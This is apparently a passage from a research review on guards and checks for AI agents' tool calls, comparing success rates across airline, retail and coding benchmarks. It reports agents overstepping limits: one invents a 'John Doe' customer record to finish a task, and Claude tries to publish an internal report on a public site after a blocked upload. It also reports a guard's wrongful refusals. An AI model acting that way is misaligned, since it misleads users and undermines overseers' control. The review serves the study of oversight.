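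Sah and colleagues ran two open models on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, three times each. Each model planned, acted and judged its own proposals.

| Model and tasks | No guard: completed / completed safely | Judge with the policy: completed / completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
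| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

These results don't support the survey's explanation. Safe success was already close to zero without a guard, so blocking can't have caused the low rate. The paper's main example of an invented identifier also comes from an unguarded agent. When a customer hesitated to share personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted these details, and the agent completed the task.

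The judge would probably have allowed that lookup too, because it was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer. The guard had allowed this route from the start, so the agent didn't need to find a new one.

The study's low completion rates are also weaker evidence of poor recovery than they appear, because agents completed only 21.3% of tasks even when the judge rejected nothing and no tool returned an error. The rate was slightly lower, at 18.7%, when the judge rejected something but no tool returned an error. It fell to 7.7% when a run had both a rejection and a tool error.

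Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, because nobody has replicated the figures. Both models are small by current standards. Agent-C, tested on the same benchmark with different rules, doubled the share of retail tasks that a larger model completed without a violation, so a guard doesn't have to leave safe success near zero.

Sah and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a check that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session. This is a provenance rule, like the one for payees in the banking runs. To stop the "John Doe" lookup, the check would also have to compare the name and postcode with what the customer wrote.

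The objection still matters, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude worked around restrictions. A guard is more likely to stop such workarounds if its rules cover an action's result as well as the command. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt because it would have sent the report outside the company, and then asked the user what to do.

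When a guard blocks an action, the user often wants the agent to look for another route. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 current coding agents 89 programming tasks under security restrictions that many companies use. The operating system limited network access, file changes and administrator rights, and the agents learned of these limits only through ordinary error messages. In 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks, nearly all of the added cost came from workarounds that stayed within the restrictions, such as building a tool from source when the agent couldn't download it. A guard that punished any second attempt would prevent useful workarounds like these as well as harmful ones.

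### The usual loss of completed tasks

The restrictions in *Permission Denied* lowered every agent's success rate by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised the cost of running the agents by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost, so a company that compared only completed tasks would miss most of the restrictions' effect.

The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions. The share of runs that stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%, so the agents rarely gave up and told the user that a restriction was in the way.

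Davidovich and colleagues also found a way to predict the loss. Before looking at the agents' results, they ran each task's standard solution under the restrictions. Agents' success fell by about 2 points on tasks where that solution still worked, which could be due to chance, and by 15.8 points on tasks where it failed but another solution worked. A company could run the same check on its own routine tasks before turning on a new policy.

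Checking actions also takes computation. In *The Verifier Tax*, agents with a judge used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without one. The judge accounts for only part of this increase, because the agents with a judge also had a separate planning step.

### When blocking raises task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found the opposite effect on τ²-bench's airline tasks. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. If an agent cancels a reservation it should have kept, it gets no error message and so has no reason to repair the damage. In 78% of the observed failures, the database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

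Before each change, four added checks written in ordinary code compare the proposed call with the airline's records. One determines whether the policy allows a cancellation, one checks baggage allowances, one prevents changes to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before changing it. If a check blocks the call, the agent gets the reason and can try something else.

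With gpt-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a second test with new random seeds, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks completed in all five attempts increased from 8% to 26%.

The checks fired in 83 of 250 runs, spread over 26 of the 50 tasks. The gain came mainly from those 26 tasks, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

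In one of these tasks, which resembles the refund case, a customer lies about the facts to get a cancellation. The check uses the airline's record, so the lie doesn't affect its result. Across several model settings, agents with the checks handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16.

Reddy and colleagues then compared each refusal with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a refusal as correct if the reference solution didn't make the refused change. They included a fifth check, on basic-economy tickets, and measured how success changed when they removed each check from the set.

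| Check | Refusals | Correct refusals | Change in success without it, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation allowed | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Record read first | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | +4 |

The baggage check was wrong 95% of the time. An overall gain can hide a rule like this, so a company should review each rule's refusals separately. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with almost all of the gain, but removing it lowered success by only two points, so its share is uncertain. Its refusals were all correct. The passenger check also made no mistakes, yet success was higher without it. A correct refusal prevents a violation but doesn't necessarily help the agent finish its task, and differences this small may be noise.

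The checks didn't help when the agent couldn't find a permitted alternative. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the checks made results worse on three tasks. That test had only five attempts per task and wasn't replicated.

A guard adds little when the tools already enforce the policy. In τ²-bench's retail setting, a forbidden call returns an error and changes nothing. With a set of checks for eight retail tasks, the success rate was 57.8%, compared with 62.5% without them. The difference could be chance, but a bug in the checks also blocked some corrected calls.

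All the gains come from one simulated airline, and the researchers wrote the checks with the test tasks in view. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the block from the effect of the reason given for it.

### Whether feedback or a second look does the work

*Think Before You Act* comes closer to separating the two. Its guard, JevAct, discards a rejected proposal and lists what is wrong with it. The agent can correct the call, ask the user for missing information or explain why it can't do what the user wants. The agent sees the list for only one attempt, so old criticism doesn't accumulate in the conversation.

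An agent might improve simply because it gets to think again. To test this, the developers built a version that sent every proposed change back to the agent once without checking it. The results are for GPT-4.1 on the 50 airline tasks, with one attempt each.

| Version | Task success |
|---|---|
| No guard | 50.0% |
| Every change returned once, unchecked | 50.0% |
| Learned model's questions only | 57.1% |
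| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Code checks and learned model | 72.0% |

A second look alone did not help GPT-4.1, and most of the gain came from code that compares the call with the records. But a second look alone did help another agent model, gpt-oss-120b. In a test with three attempts per task, returning every change to the agent once raised the share of tasks it completed in all three attempts from 32% to 42%, as much as the full guard did. There is no sign that the guard's verdicts mattered for that agent. A company could run the same comparison to find out whether its own guard's judgments are useful.

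JevAct's large gains on telecom support disappeared when the developers used a different language model to play the customer. With that model, the change was −1.8 points (95% interval from −7.9 to +4.4).

The learned part of the guard costs less than a fifth of a cent per airline task, compared with one to two cents for a commercial language model answering the same questions. But feedback can't correct an error the guard doesn't detect. The developers labelled 260 proposed changes from trial runs and found 101 that were wrong. In 42 of those, the answer to every question was acceptable, because the questions cover the company's policy and not what the customer asked for.
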